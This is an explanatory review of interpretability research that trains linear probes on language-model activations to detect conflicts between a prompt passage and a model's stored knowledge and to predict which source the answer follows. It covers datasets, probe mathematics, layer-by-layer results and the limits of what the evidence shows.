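# Internal signals of conflict between a passage and a language model's stored knowledge

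## What a context-memory conflict is and how a probe reads activations

A large language model can draw an answer from its weights, which are the numbers set during training, or from its prompt, which often includes a document that a search system retrieved. Whatever the model can answer from its weights alone is its parametric knowledge, or memory, and the information in the prompt is contextual knowledge. A context-memory conflict occurs when a passage in the prompt supports a different answer from the one the model gives without it. Since 2024, several groups have looked for signs of these conflicts inside models by training simple classifiers, called probes, on activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes the prompt.

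A model asked only whom the United States fought in the First World War might answer Germany. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) replaces Germany with Taiwan in a genuine passage, which then reports that the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. In the paper's illustration, the model still answers Germany when this passage is placed before the question.

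Three things may happen at this point, and much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish them. The model may register the contradiction, which means only that its internal activations differ systematically from those an agreeing passage would produce, not that it is aware of the contradiction. It selects a source when it answers Taiwan or Germany, or occasionally something else. It may also disclose the disagreement by telling the user that the passage does not fit what it would otherwise have said.

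None of these determines the others. A model could answer Taiwan without comment while its activations carry a clear trace of the contradiction. It could also answer Germany because the passage hardly affected its computation. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) scored selection and disclosure separately in the answers of five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Some answers, most visibly from the Gemini and Qwen models, flagged the contradiction and then adopted the passage's claim. Registration is harder to study because it requires access to a model's activations. Most of that work therefore uses open models of about 1 to 9 billion parameters, while the evidence on frontier models comes from the text they produce.

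If the prompt holds two passages, one naming Germany and the other Taiwan, there is also an inter-context conflict, because the two passages contradict each other. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), treats the two types separately and adds a third, intra-memory conflict, where a model gives different answers to rewordings of one question. Someone who had never heard of the war could find the inter-context conflict by comparing the passages. The prompt alone doesn't reveal the context-memory conflict, which depends on what this particular model would have said without the passages. The same passage can conflict with one model's knowledge and not with another's, so Xu and colleagues tell users of conflict datasets to select the items that match the tested model's knowledge.

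Xu and colleagues give two main causes of conflict between a passage and a model's memory. The world may have changed since training, so that the passage is right and the memory is out of date, or the passage may contain misinformation. Even a perfect conflict detector would therefore not show whether to believe the passage or the memory.

### Finding out what a model remembers

Researchers usually test what a model has stored by closed-book questioning, in which they ask the question without the passage and record the answer. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) have the model pick its most probable token at every step, and they include three solved examples in the prompt so that all answers have the same format.

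The recorded answer need not be true. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) count whatever the model produces as parametric knowledge, even if it says that Paris is the capital of Italy. Small models are often wrong. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked eight models questions from PopQA, a collection about named entities, without giving them any passage. Llama2-7B answered 75.9% of the questions incorrectly and GPT-4 48.7%. The researchers kept these wrong answers and discarded only the cases where a model gave no answer, so the conflicting passage is sometimes the correct one. For example, one model recalled Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage built to contradict it named the real producer, Otto Preminger.

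A single closed-book answer can also be unstable. Xie and colleagues had each model write out the background to its answer, then gave it that text as evidence and asked again. On PopQA the answer changed in 2.3% of cases for Llama2-70B and in 16.6% for Vicuna-33B, and they dropped those questions. Luo and colleagues were stricter and kept a question only if every model in the study answered it correctly at least 80% of the time, which left 86 of 150 sampled questions. Tighidet and colleagues remove questions that give their answer away, such as where Princeton University Press has its headquarters. Without these filters, researchers could label a prompt "conflict" when the model never had a firm answer for the passage to contradict, and the probe would be trained on wrong labels.

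### Building the contradiction

The easiest way to create a conflict is to swap an entity. NQSwap applies the Germany-to-Taiwan swap to Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with matching Wikipedia pages. Software finds answers that are people, dates, numbers, organisations or places, and replaces every mention of them in the passage with another answer of the same type. The copy used in *CoCoA* (2025), a study of how to decode answers under conflict, has 4,000 items.

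Swapping the answer in a passage can introduce errors. Longpre and colleagues asked human graders whether the new answer fit grammatically, and it did in 84% of cases, against 98% for the original passages. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, describe a worse problem, in which the new answer doesn't match other details in the passage. In their example, the founder of Victoria's Secret has become Patrick Denham, but his wife is still Gaye Raymond. They found such mismatches in 27.5% of the swapped documents they examined. For their own dataset, Macnoise, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite the passage at about the same length so that it still answers the question but no longer supports the original answer. The sample they checked had no such mismatches. They designed Macnoise for disagreement among retrieved documents, but probe researchers have since used its passages to study conflicts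 with a model's memory.

Xie and colleagues built ConflictQA from the model's own answers rather than from existing texts. If the model names Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, they change the name to Jeff Dean and have ChatGPT write a passage supporting the new answer. A separate language-inference model then checks that each passage supports its answer.

Models respond differently depending on how the conflicting passage was made. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, models tended to stick to memory when the passage came from a swap, and mostly followed passages that ChatGPT had written whole. The method may also affect probes, since a classifier could learn to recognise clumsy editing instead of contradiction, and control tests need to rule this out. Tighidet and colleagues replace long passages with one-line statements, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan",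 choosing false answers to which the model assigns a very low probability. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned the false claim in training, but the sentence is also surprising as text, which is not quite the same as contradicting a memory.

Researchers use this material to build two groups of prompts, pairing each question once with a passage that supports the model's memory and once with a passage that contradicts it. They then train a probe for the conflict signal to tell the groups apart. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) uses the same design, with one probe per layer. To study source selection, researchers keep only the contradicting prompts and label each by the answer the model gave. Because the two tasks use different labels, even on the prompts they share, success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

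### Where researchers look inside the model

A model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta that several of these studies use, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between token positions, so the vector for "fight" in the question can include information from "Taiwan" in the passage. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small feed-forward network, then processes the vector at each position separately.

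Neither block replaces the vector. Each reads from it and adds a result back, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe, and they call the running sum the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the update at one token position is

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where h_l is the residual stream after layer l, a_l is what the attention block adds and m_l is what the MLP block adds. Whatever a layer writes stays in the sum until another layer removes it, which is why a later layer, or a researcher, can still read it. "Activations" covers all of these vectors, and Zhao and colleagues probe h, a and m separately.

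These models process text from left to right, so the vector at a given position can hold information only from that token and the ones before it. The vectors at "declared war on" cannot reflect the contradiction, because "Taiwan" comes later. By the last token of the prompt, the passage and the question are both available, and the vector at that position, after the final layer, determines the first token of the answer. Zhao and colleagues give this reason for probing there. The model has also not started its answer at that point, so the probe cannot succeed by detecting what the model has written. Tighidet and colleagues read activations at other positions, namely the swapped object and the subject and relation in the question that follows.

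### From a vector to a score

Probing is older than today's chat models; Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed it as an established way to test whether a network's representations contain some linguistic property. The linear version takes an activation vector x, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

P(y=1 | x) = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

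Here y = 1 stands for a contradicting passage and y = 0 for an agreeing one. Logistic regression picks the w and b that make the correct labels of the training prompts most probable, without changing the language model. (Zhao and colleagues write the formula without b.)

A probe can fit its training data by chance when each vector has thousands of entries and there are perhaps only a few thousand prompts. Zhao and colleagues therefore penalise large weights, repeat the training with 20 random seeds, and never let the same question appear in both the training and test sets.

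To see what the weights do, suppose the vector has two entries instead of 4,096. A contradiction adds 1 to the first entry, and a long passage adds 2 to both. Logistic regression could learn the weights w = (4, −4) and the bias b = −2.

| Prompt | Activation x | w·x + b | P(conflict) | Mean-difference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short passage, agrees | (0, 0) | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Short passage, contradicts | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
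| Long passage, agrees | (2, 2) | −2 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Long passage, contradicts | (3, 2) | 2 | 0.88 | 3 |

The probe separates the prompts perfectly by putting a negative weight on the second entry. A contradiction never affects that entry, but subtracting it cancels the effect of length.

The last column comes from a simpler method that requires no fitting. It subtracts the average of the agreeing vectors, (1, 1), from the average of the contradicting ones, (2, 1). The result, (1, 0), is the mean-difference direction, and a prompt's score is the dot product of its vector with that direction. In this example, the method detects contradictions less well than the probe, since the long agreeing passage scores higher than the short contradicting one. But its direction is exactly what a contradiction adds. Adding (1, 0) to the vector of an agreeing prompt gives the vector of its contradicting twin,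 whereas a step along the probe's direction, (1, −1), leads to a point where no prompt lies. Pairing the prompts helps because the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

The toy example exaggerates the loss in detection. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe the same weakness of logistic regression. On true and false statements in Llama 2 models, they found that mean-difference probes were about as accurate and that their directions had more influence on the model's output. The difference between the two directions matters mainly for steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations during generation to see whether behaviour changes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range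 of directions between these two in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detection was never the best for steering, which worked better with directions closer to the mean difference.

Accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measure how well a probe does on prompts it has not seen. Suppose a probe gives three contradicting prompts probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three agreeing prompts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a cut-off at 0.5, it classifies four of the six correctly, an accuracy of 67%. AUROC needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a random contradicting prompt scores above a random agreeing one, with ties counting half. Only one of the nine possible pairs is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Calculated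 the same way, the AUROC for the mean-difference column in the table is 0.75.

Accuracy can change while the AUROC stays the same. If all six probabilities were halved, accuracy at the old cut-off would drop to 50%, but the AUROC would stay at 0.89 because the order would not change. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Tighidet and colleagues balance their test sets so that guessing gives 50% accuracy, but if one real prompt in twenty contained a conflict, a useless detector that never reported one would be 95% accurate.

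Even a perfect probe score shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations, not that the model uses it. The researcher supplies w, and the network itself need not compute w·x. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later step reads. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes on small recurrent networks recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise. A more direct test is to remove a direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) did this for directions that predict whether a model will flip its answer. In Qwen-1.5B, the direction predicted flips better than chance, with a probe score of 0.632, but removing it changed nothing.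 Removing a direction that scored 0.778 cut flips by 4.8 percentage points.

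## Probes that detect a contradiction between a passage and stored knowledge

Zhao and colleagues first showed that a linear probe can detect a context-memory conflict in an experiment published in October 2024. An existing method was slow because it prompted the model several times, first to write out what it knew and then to compare this with the passage sentence by sentence. A probe adds almost no computation, because it uses activations that the model computes anyway, and its result is available before the answer begins.

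### The experiment on Llama3-8B

The main experiment used Llama3-8B and NQSwap. Each question has two prompts that differ only in the passage. One passage supports the answer the model is supposed to remember (for example, Germany), and the other supports the substitute (Taiwan).

At the last token of the prompt, the researchers read the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in each of the 32 layers, and they trained a separate logistic regression for each, 96 in all. Training minimises

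L = −log P(y = y_i | x) + λ‖W‖₁

where y_i is the correct label for the prompt, ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights, and λ, set to 0.0003, determines how much large weights cost. This kind of penalty, called L1, pushes many of the weights to zero, so the probe tends to rely on a limited number of the vector's 4,096 entries.

In the early layers, the probes did no better than guessing. The signal appeared around layer 8 and was strongest at layers 13 and 14, where the probe on the residual stream classified about 90% of the prompts correctly. Performance then declined slightly through the last layer.

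The attention and MLP probes improved along with the residual-stream probe up to layer 14, then fell well below it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later blocks add no further information about the conflict. If so, the middle layers write the signal into the residual stream, which carries it forward.

### Repeating it on other models and data

The same group repeated the experiment on Llama2-7B with three datasets, and the signal again peaked at around layers 13 to 14 and then gradually weakened. Only one of the datasets, NQSwap, swaps names in existing passages, so traces left by such edits cannot fully explain the signal. However, the researchers did not train a probe on one dataset and test it on another, so the probes may rely on different cues even though their curves look alike.

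In a follow-up, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, the same group (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) probed Google's larger Gemma2-9B alongside Llama2-7B on NQSwap. In both models, AUROC rose from the first layer to the middle layers and then fell, especially for the attention and MLP outputs. They mainly wanted to edit activations to change the answer, and used the detection result to identify layers that might matter for that.

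An independent reproduction by Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026), *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, found lower accuracy. They trained the same kind of probe on Llama3-8B with their copy of NQSwap, which has 4,746 pairs of prompts, and reached about 80% accuracy at layer 13. That layer is close to the one in the original study, but the error rate is twice as high. Their L1 penalty of 0.0006 was also twice as strong, which may explain part of the gap. For Llama3-8B, 80 to 90% is therefore a safer estimate than 90%.

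Laraspata and colleagues then tested whether their conflict probes could separate correct answers from invented ones. They gave Llama3-8B questions paired with answers of both kinds from other models, and assumed that an invented answer would contradict what Llama3-8B knew. The AUROC stayed close to 0.5. They didn't ask Llama3-8B the questions closed-book, so in many cases it may have had no stored answer for the invented one to contradict. It is also possible that the probes respond to something much narrower than falsehood, such as a passage in which one name has changed.

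*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) found the signal in another model family, though deeper in the network. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probes trained on 852 NQSwap activations reached 56% accuracy on unseen questions at layer 8, 88% at layer 20 and 82% at layer 28, the last layer.

Yen's paper also shows why both versions of a question must stay together in either the training set or the test set. In an earlier run, Yen split the prompts at random, so one version could land in the training set and the other in the test set. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24%, far worse than guessing. At that depth the vector probably reflects the question much more than the contradiction. If the Taiwan version is in the training set, labelled as a conflict, the probe associates that question with conflict and wrongly applies the same label to the Germany version in the test set. Keeping the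 pairs together raised accuracy to 56%. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by never using the same question in both training and test.

### What the rise and fall across layers means

Probes score poorly in the early layers because both prompts end in the same words, so the vectors at the last token start out identical. They can differ only after attention blocks have moved information from the passage to that position. Comparing the passage with memory also requires some trace of the remembered answer, which the model has to retrieve while it processes the question. In Llama3-8B, the signal appears a quarter of the way through the network and peaks before the halfway point, which is consistent with both steps happening in those layers.

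The profile is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The probe reads a single position, and the contradiction may have left a trace at an earlier one, such as the word "Taiwan" or the middle of the question. The profile also doesn't show that the model compares the passage with a memory. A probe that detected only the oddness of an altered passage could produce much the same curve, because that information would have to reach the last token through the same attention blocks.

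The decline after layer 14 is harder to interpret. Later layers may add a lot of information about the coming answer to the vector that holds the conflict signal. A linear probe would then have more to filter out, and the L1 penalty limits how many entries it can use to do so. The decline is small, and a lower probe score doesn't show that later layers have removed the signal or that the model has resolved the conflict.

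The penalty on large weights complicates the comparison between layers in another way. When activations are small, as they often are early in a network, a probe needs larger weights to reach the same confidence, so the penalty is larger. Unless researchers rescale the activations first, part of the rise could come from how the probe was trained and not from the language model.

Zhao and colleagues also infer that the model selects a source after it has detected the conflict, since their probes for source selection peak at around layers 16 to 17, slightly later than the conflict probes. A gap of two or three layers is weak evidence for this, because one property can become readable later than another without depending on it.

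### Detecting conflict token by token during reasoning

These probes take one reading just before the answer starts. A reasoning model may write several hundred tokens before it answers, and the conflict can appear at any of them. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, built a detector that classifies each token as the model generates it. They tested three open models that accept images and write out their reasoning: R1-Onevision-7B and Ocean-R1-7B, which both derive from Qwen2.5-VL, and Llama-3.2V-11B-cot.

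When images are involved, the model has three sources of information, and any two of the image, the text and its memory can conflict. The researchers created conflicts between image and memory with generated pictures that defy common sense, such as a boat sailing on desert sand. They created conflicts between image and text by pairing real photographs with false descriptions. Conflicts between text and memory come closest to the passage experiments. For these, the researchers took questions from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to attract common misconceptions, and listed the wrong answers in the prompt. They asked the model whether these were the reasons and told it to answer from its own knowledge if not.

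The models produced about 7,500 chains of reasoning. GPT-5 split these into about 155,000 short factual claims and labelled each as supported or as showing one of the three conflicts. Human annotators checked about a tenth of the labels and agreed closely with one another (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Every token in a claim received the claim's label.

The probe is a four-way version of logistic regression:

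P(z | h_t) = softmax(W h_t + b)

Here h_t is the residual stream at token t, W has one row of weights for each class, and softmax turns the four scores into probabilities. The classes are the three kinds of conflict and "no conflict". On average, only 4 to 7% of a model's tokens belonged to a conflicting claim, so Tang and colleagues weighted errors on rare classes more heavily to keep the probe from always choosing "no conflict". Missing a token from a text-memory conflict counted about 12 times as much as a mistake on a "no conflict" token.

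Even so, the detector missed 46.6% of the conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. If 5% of tokens were in conflict, it would correctly flag about 27 of every 1,000 tokens and wrongly flag about 107, so four out of five flags would be wrong. Many words in a conflicting claim are unremarkable in themselves, which explains some of the misses. The detector did worst on conflicts between image and memory, where it missed 67.1% of the tokens.

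The probe was much better at classifying conflicts than at detecting them. Among the tokens it detected, it correctly classified 99.4% of those from text-memory conflicts, 94.8% from image-text conflicts and 80.7% from image-memory conflicts. Adding up the detections over each chain of reasoning gave a perfect score for text-memory conflicts in both R1-Onevision and Llama-3.2V.

Tang and colleagues compared this linear probe with a small neural network that had three hidden layers. For both, they scored each claim by the highest probability given to any of its tokens. For text-memory conflicts, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 across the three models, compared with 0.93 to 0.95 for the network. The network was better at recognising claims without a conflict (0.97 to 0.99, against 0.93 to 0.95). They conclude that the models represent conflict in an approximately linear form,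 and the extra layers do seem to add little.

The scores by claim overestimate live performance because they depend on knowing where each claim begins and ends, which GPT-5 worked out only after the model had finished writing. Over all tokens, the linear probe's AUROC for text-memory conflicts was still high, at 0.92 to 0.97.

A bigger difficulty is that GPT-5 labeled a claim as a text-memory conflict if it repeated a falsehood from the prompt. If the model had rejected the falsehood, its claim would have been labeled as supported, even though the prompt contradicted its memory just as much. The detector is therefore trained largely on the outcome of the conflict, so it partly tests which source the model followed. "Memory" here also means the correct answer according to TruthfulQA, not the answer the model gives without the misleading text.

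The near-perfect separation of the three kinds of conflict may also have a mundane explanation. Each kind came from its own collection of questions and had its own prompt style, so the probe could succeed by identifying the collection. Tang and colleagues respond to concerns about artefacts by pointing out that the pattern holds in three models. But all three models received prompts built in the same way, so their agreement does not rule out this explanation.

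### How the depth varies between models

In the two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, detection was best between layers 15 and 22 of 28 and declined towards the final layers. In Llama-3.2V, detection was still strong at layer 39 of 40, which the researchers chose for their main tests. They say detection peaks at roughly 70 to 80% of the depth of all three models and list layer 39 as 78%, but 39 out of 40 is 98%.

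| Model | Conflict the probe detects | Strongest reported layer | Share of depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Swapped passage against memory | 13–14 of 32 | 41–44% | 80–90% accuracy |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Swapped passage against memory | 20 of 28 | 71% | 88% accuracy |
| R1-Onevision-7B, Ocean-R1-7B | False text against known facts, during reasoning | 20 of 28 | 71% | AUROC 0.99 by claim |
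| Llama-3.2V-11B-cot | False text against known facts, during reasoning | 39 of 40 | 98% | AUROC 0.98 by claim |

The scores in the last column are not comparable across tasks, but the layers can be compared. Layer 20 stands out in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the two reasoning models, which all belong to the Qwen2.5 family, although one probe used a short question-answering prompt and the others used long chains of reasoning about images. In the Llama models, by contrast, the layers that stand out differ by more than half the depth of the network. The model's family may therefore matter as much as the task, but testing this would require running both tasks on the same model. The phrase "the middle layers" fits the Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and Gemma2-9B, but describes the other models poorly.

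GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, is the largest model in which researchers have traced a comparable signal layer by layer. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* covers this model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it studies inter-context conflict, which is conflict between parts of the prompt, so a probe can succeed without using the model's stored knowledge. The paper distinguishes six types of conflict, with about 800 to 1,000 pairs of prompts for each. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for most types reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers, and GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern.

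The layer at which a conflict became readable depended on the type of conflict. Conflicts over dates and over two people with the same name became readable earliest, and those involving misinformation or several steps of inference became readable later. For differences of perspective, the signal peaked in the middle layers and then weakened, as it does for swapped passages in Llama3-8B.

The probe's performance depended even more on how openly the documents disagreed. Its AUROC was high and stable in every layer for short arguments that explicitly support or reject a claim, but near chance for news articles that describe the same event while selecting and framing the facts differently. Entity swaps are explicit disagreements, so the accuracies of 80 to 90% on NQSwap may overstate how well a probe would do on real documents that disagree by implication.

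High scores in the first layers are also somewhat suspect. For one set of logic problems, the AUROC was high from the start, before the model could have done much of the reasoning needed to find the contradiction. The conflicting versions contained added statements, and the probe may have responded to their wording or length.

Two other studies examine signals that are easily confused with this one. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) reports detecting conflicts in Llama3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, with accuracy improving towards the later layers. Its labels, however, record whether the answer followed the prompt or memory, so its probes predict which source the model uses. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) examines models that had stored inconsistent information about the same subject. In all four of its models, these intra-memory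 conflicts often arose and were resolved in the final layers, much later than the signal for a swapped passage in Llama3-8B.

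## Probes that predict which source the answer will come from

Detecting a conflict between a passage and a model's memory isn't enough to predict which one the model will follow, so researchers train the probe to predict that choice instead. Every prompt now contains a conflict, and the label records whether the model answered Taiwan, as in the passage, or Germany, as it would have without the passage.

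The prediction experiments therefore lack the matched pairs of the detection experiments, in which each question appeared once with an agreeing passage and once with a contradicting one, so anything peculiar to the question cancelled out. A model that always picks its most probable token gives only one answer to each prompt, so the questions it answers from the passage are different from the ones it answers from memory. The two groups of questions may differ in how famous the people are, how hard the questions are, or how plausible the false answer sounds.

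*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such differences can be. On NQSwap, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave only the remembered answer to 42.6% of easy questions and 12.4% of hard ones. Increasing the amount of contradicting context eightfold cut the overall share from 33.7% to 17.1%. A probe that only learned to recognise hard questions would therefore predict the answer's source better than guessing.

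Some answers fit neither label. With a single passage, 17% of the same model's answers on NQSwap contained both candidates or neither, as did 27% on Macnoise. Bae and colleagues keep a third category, "other", in their study of code generation, but most probe studies drop these cases. Dropping them makes the task simpler than it would be in use, where nobody knows in advance which answers will be unclassifiable.

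Probes are also harder to train and evaluate when a model nearly always answers from the same source. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single passage in 94 to 100% of cases. Such models produce very few answers from memory on which to train a probe, and simply predicting the passage every time would almost always be correct. Llama3-8B is less one-sided. In Zhao and colleagues' steering study, it gave the remembered answer to about 27% of NQSwap questions and 19% of Macnoise questions without any intervention.

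### The second experiment on the Llama models

For their source-selection experiment, Zhao and colleagues used only the prompts with contradicting passages and sorted them by Llama3-8B's answer. They again trained a logistic regression at each layer on the last token of the prompt. Performance improved gradually from the first layer to layer 16. In further runs with Macnoise and with Llama2-7B, the best layer was around 17. The conflict probes had peaked at layers 13 to 14 in both models.

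The researchers also compared the two groups without a probe, using three indices to measure how much a few large entries dominate each vector. They call this skewness, although in statistics that word usually means asymmetry.

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries' distances from their mean, measured in standard deviations, so a few extreme entries raise it sharply. The Gini index, which economists use for incomes, is 0 when all entries are equally large and approaches 1 when a single entry holds everything. The Hoyer index compares two ways of measuring a vector's size:

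Hoyer(x) = (√d − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√d − 1)

Here d is the number of entries, ‖x‖₁ (the L1 norm) is the sum of their absolute values, and ‖x‖₂ (the L2 norm) is the vector's ordinary length. The vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have length 2, but the first has a Hoyer index of 0 and the second has an index of 1.

Llama3-8B's residual stream was significantly more skewed between layers 20 and 30 when the model answered from the passage than when it answered from memory. In Llama2-7B, the difference began at layer 17. The results were similar on Macnoise and ConflictQA, but the separate outputs of the attention and MLP blocks showed no clear pattern.

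The L1 and L2 norms did not differ significantly between the groups, so following the passage doesn't simply make the activations bigger. The norms can't be exactly equal across the groups, though, because the Hoyer index depends only on the ratio of L1 to L2, but a small difference is enough. For a vector with 4,096 entries, if the ratio falls from 51 to 50, the index rises from 0.206 to 0.222, and variation between prompts could easily hide a 2% change in one norm.

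Skewness is weaker evidence than the probe for predicting which source the model will use. The researchers report a difference in average skewness between groups, but not how well skewness sorts individual prompts. In Llama3-8B, the difference also appears several layers after the probe peaks. By then the model may already be preparing to output a particular word, and copying a name from the passage might produce a more concentrated vector than recalling one.

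### Whether the model detects the conflict before it chooses

Zhao and colleagues infer from the order of the peaks that the model chooses a source only after it detects the conflict. However, the gap between the peaks is small, and differences between the probes could produce it.

The conflict probe is trained on both versions of each question, while the selection probe is trained on fewer examples, from questions that differ in many ways. A harder task with noisier examples may require a stronger signal before a linear classifier performs best, and that alone could move the peak a few layers deeper.

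The signals also appear before the layers where probe accuracy peaks. Accuracy on the conflict task was no better than guessing until about layer 8, whereas performance on the selection task rose gradually from the first layer. If probes can partly predict the outcome that early, the signal probably comes from the question or the wording of the passage, not from a conflict the model has already detected.

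In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) kept a false claim fixed and changed only how much authority the prompt gave it. Qwen2.5-7B followed the context in 90% of high-authority prompts ("The grass is definitely purple") and in 14% of low-authority prompts, which presented the claim as an unverified rumour. Using only prompts in which the context agreed with the model's memory, they computed the mean difference between the last-token vectors of high- and low-authority prompts. On prompts where context and memory conflicted, a vector's position along this direction separated cases where the model followed the context from those where it followed memory.

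That direction represents something that influences the choice. It can't be a record of how the model resolved a conflict, because the prompts that produced it contained none. A selection probe trained on real conflicts could succeed largely by detecting influences of this kind, and its best layer would then be the one where they are easiest to detect.

The layer where the signal is easiest to read also may not be the layer that determines which source the model follows. In another test by Shih and colleagues, a direction learned from questions about US states distinguished high- from low-authority prompts about countries almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Yet swapping the activation values along that direction at any one of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers had almost no effect on which source the model followed. They tried only one layer at a time, so swapping values at several layers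 together could still have an effect.

Edits to the Llama models also cast some doubt on the idea that a model finishes detecting a conflict before it begins to choose a source. Zhao and colleagues could change the source that Llama3-8B used by editing layers 13 to 16, and for Llama2-7B they edited layers 12 to 15. The choice can therefore still be influenced in the layers where the conflict signal peaks, although the edits don't show when an unedited model settles on an answer.

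*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) concludes that the conflict arises in the later layers, where information from the passage merges with stored knowledge. The study used GPT-2 XL, an older model. It blocked attention from the last token to particular words of the prompt, in windows of nine layers, and measured how the probability of the answer changed. The last token took the passage's answer from the place where that answer appeared, and drew stored knowledge mainly from the subject's name in the passage. If the conflict does arise this late, there may be no earlier stage at which the model has detected a contradiction but not yet begun to resolve it.

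A more direct test of the order would be to remove the conflict signal at layers 13 and 14 and check whether the model's choice of source changes.

### Two answers carried through the layers together

*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) traces "entity flows", the movement of information about particular names through the network. Its account does not include a separate decision step.

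An ordinary probe isn't suited to this because its weights are fixed once training ends. It can separate two classes, but it can't be used to check a vector for information about Taiwan and then for information about Germany. The researchers therefore built an entity-aware probe. Special tokens mark the name of interest, and a small set of added weights (a rank-8 LoRA update) is trained so the model can process those markers. The researchers first checked that the probe could find information about arbitrary names in the activations, then tracked the competing answers from layer to layer.

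Knowledge from the passage and knowledge from the weights both remained present and travelled between tokens through distinct sets of attention heads, the units within an attention block that each move their own information. Pieces of knowledge competed for attention only with others from the same source. Where the sources agreed, information about the shared answer gradually accumulated, and the amount accumulated determined its influence on the output.

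Suppose the vector carries the passage's answer with strength c and the remembered answer with strength m. There is a conflict whenever both are well above zero, and the model follows the passage if c is larger when the last layer produces the first word. If c = 5 and m = 2, both the conflict and the outcome are easy to read. If c = 3.1 and m = 2.9, the conflict is just as clear, but the two outcomes are almost equally likely. Predicting the source takes a finer measurement than detecting the conflict, so a selection probe's accuracy might peak at a later layer even if the model performs no later selection step.

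A candidate answer can persist in the activations without affecting the output, and the entity-aware probe has its own trained weights, which might extract information the original model would never use. Researchers also disagree about whether separate heads handle the two sources. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise separates heads that use the prompt from heads that use stored knowledge, and probes for the source used in answering questions. But Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that highly influential heads contribute to memory and context at the same time. Citing their results, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) adds that even a small change in how strongly the two sources disagree may switch a head from favouring the passage to favouring memory, or the reverse.

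The dispute is about which heads carry the information. Li and colleagues' finding still fits the idea that both answers are present at once, and it gives little support to a division of labour in which the model uses one source and shuts off the other.

### Reading the outcome at particular words

If the outcome depends partly on the wording of the prompt, some of it may be predictable before the last token. Tighidet and colleagues looked for signs of it at particular words in four open models. They give the model a one-line false statement, such as that Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan, then repeat the sentence without its last word. If the model completes it with "Japan", they label the completion contextual knowledge. If the model gives the same answer as it did without the statement, they label it parametric knowledge. They exclude other completions.

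The researchers trained probes on the activations at the false object ("Japan") and at the subject and relation in the unfinished sentence. They divided the relations into groups and tested each probe on a group it had not seen in training. A probe could therefore succeed only with cues that carry over between topics, and not by learning, for example, that answers to questions about religion usually come from the same source.

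The best success rate was 87%, for Pythia-1.4B at layer 15, compared with 50% for guessing. Activations in the middle layers were the most informative, particularly those at the relation. This makes sense because the relation ends the prompt, so its vector can include information from both the false statement and whatever the model has retrieved about the subject.

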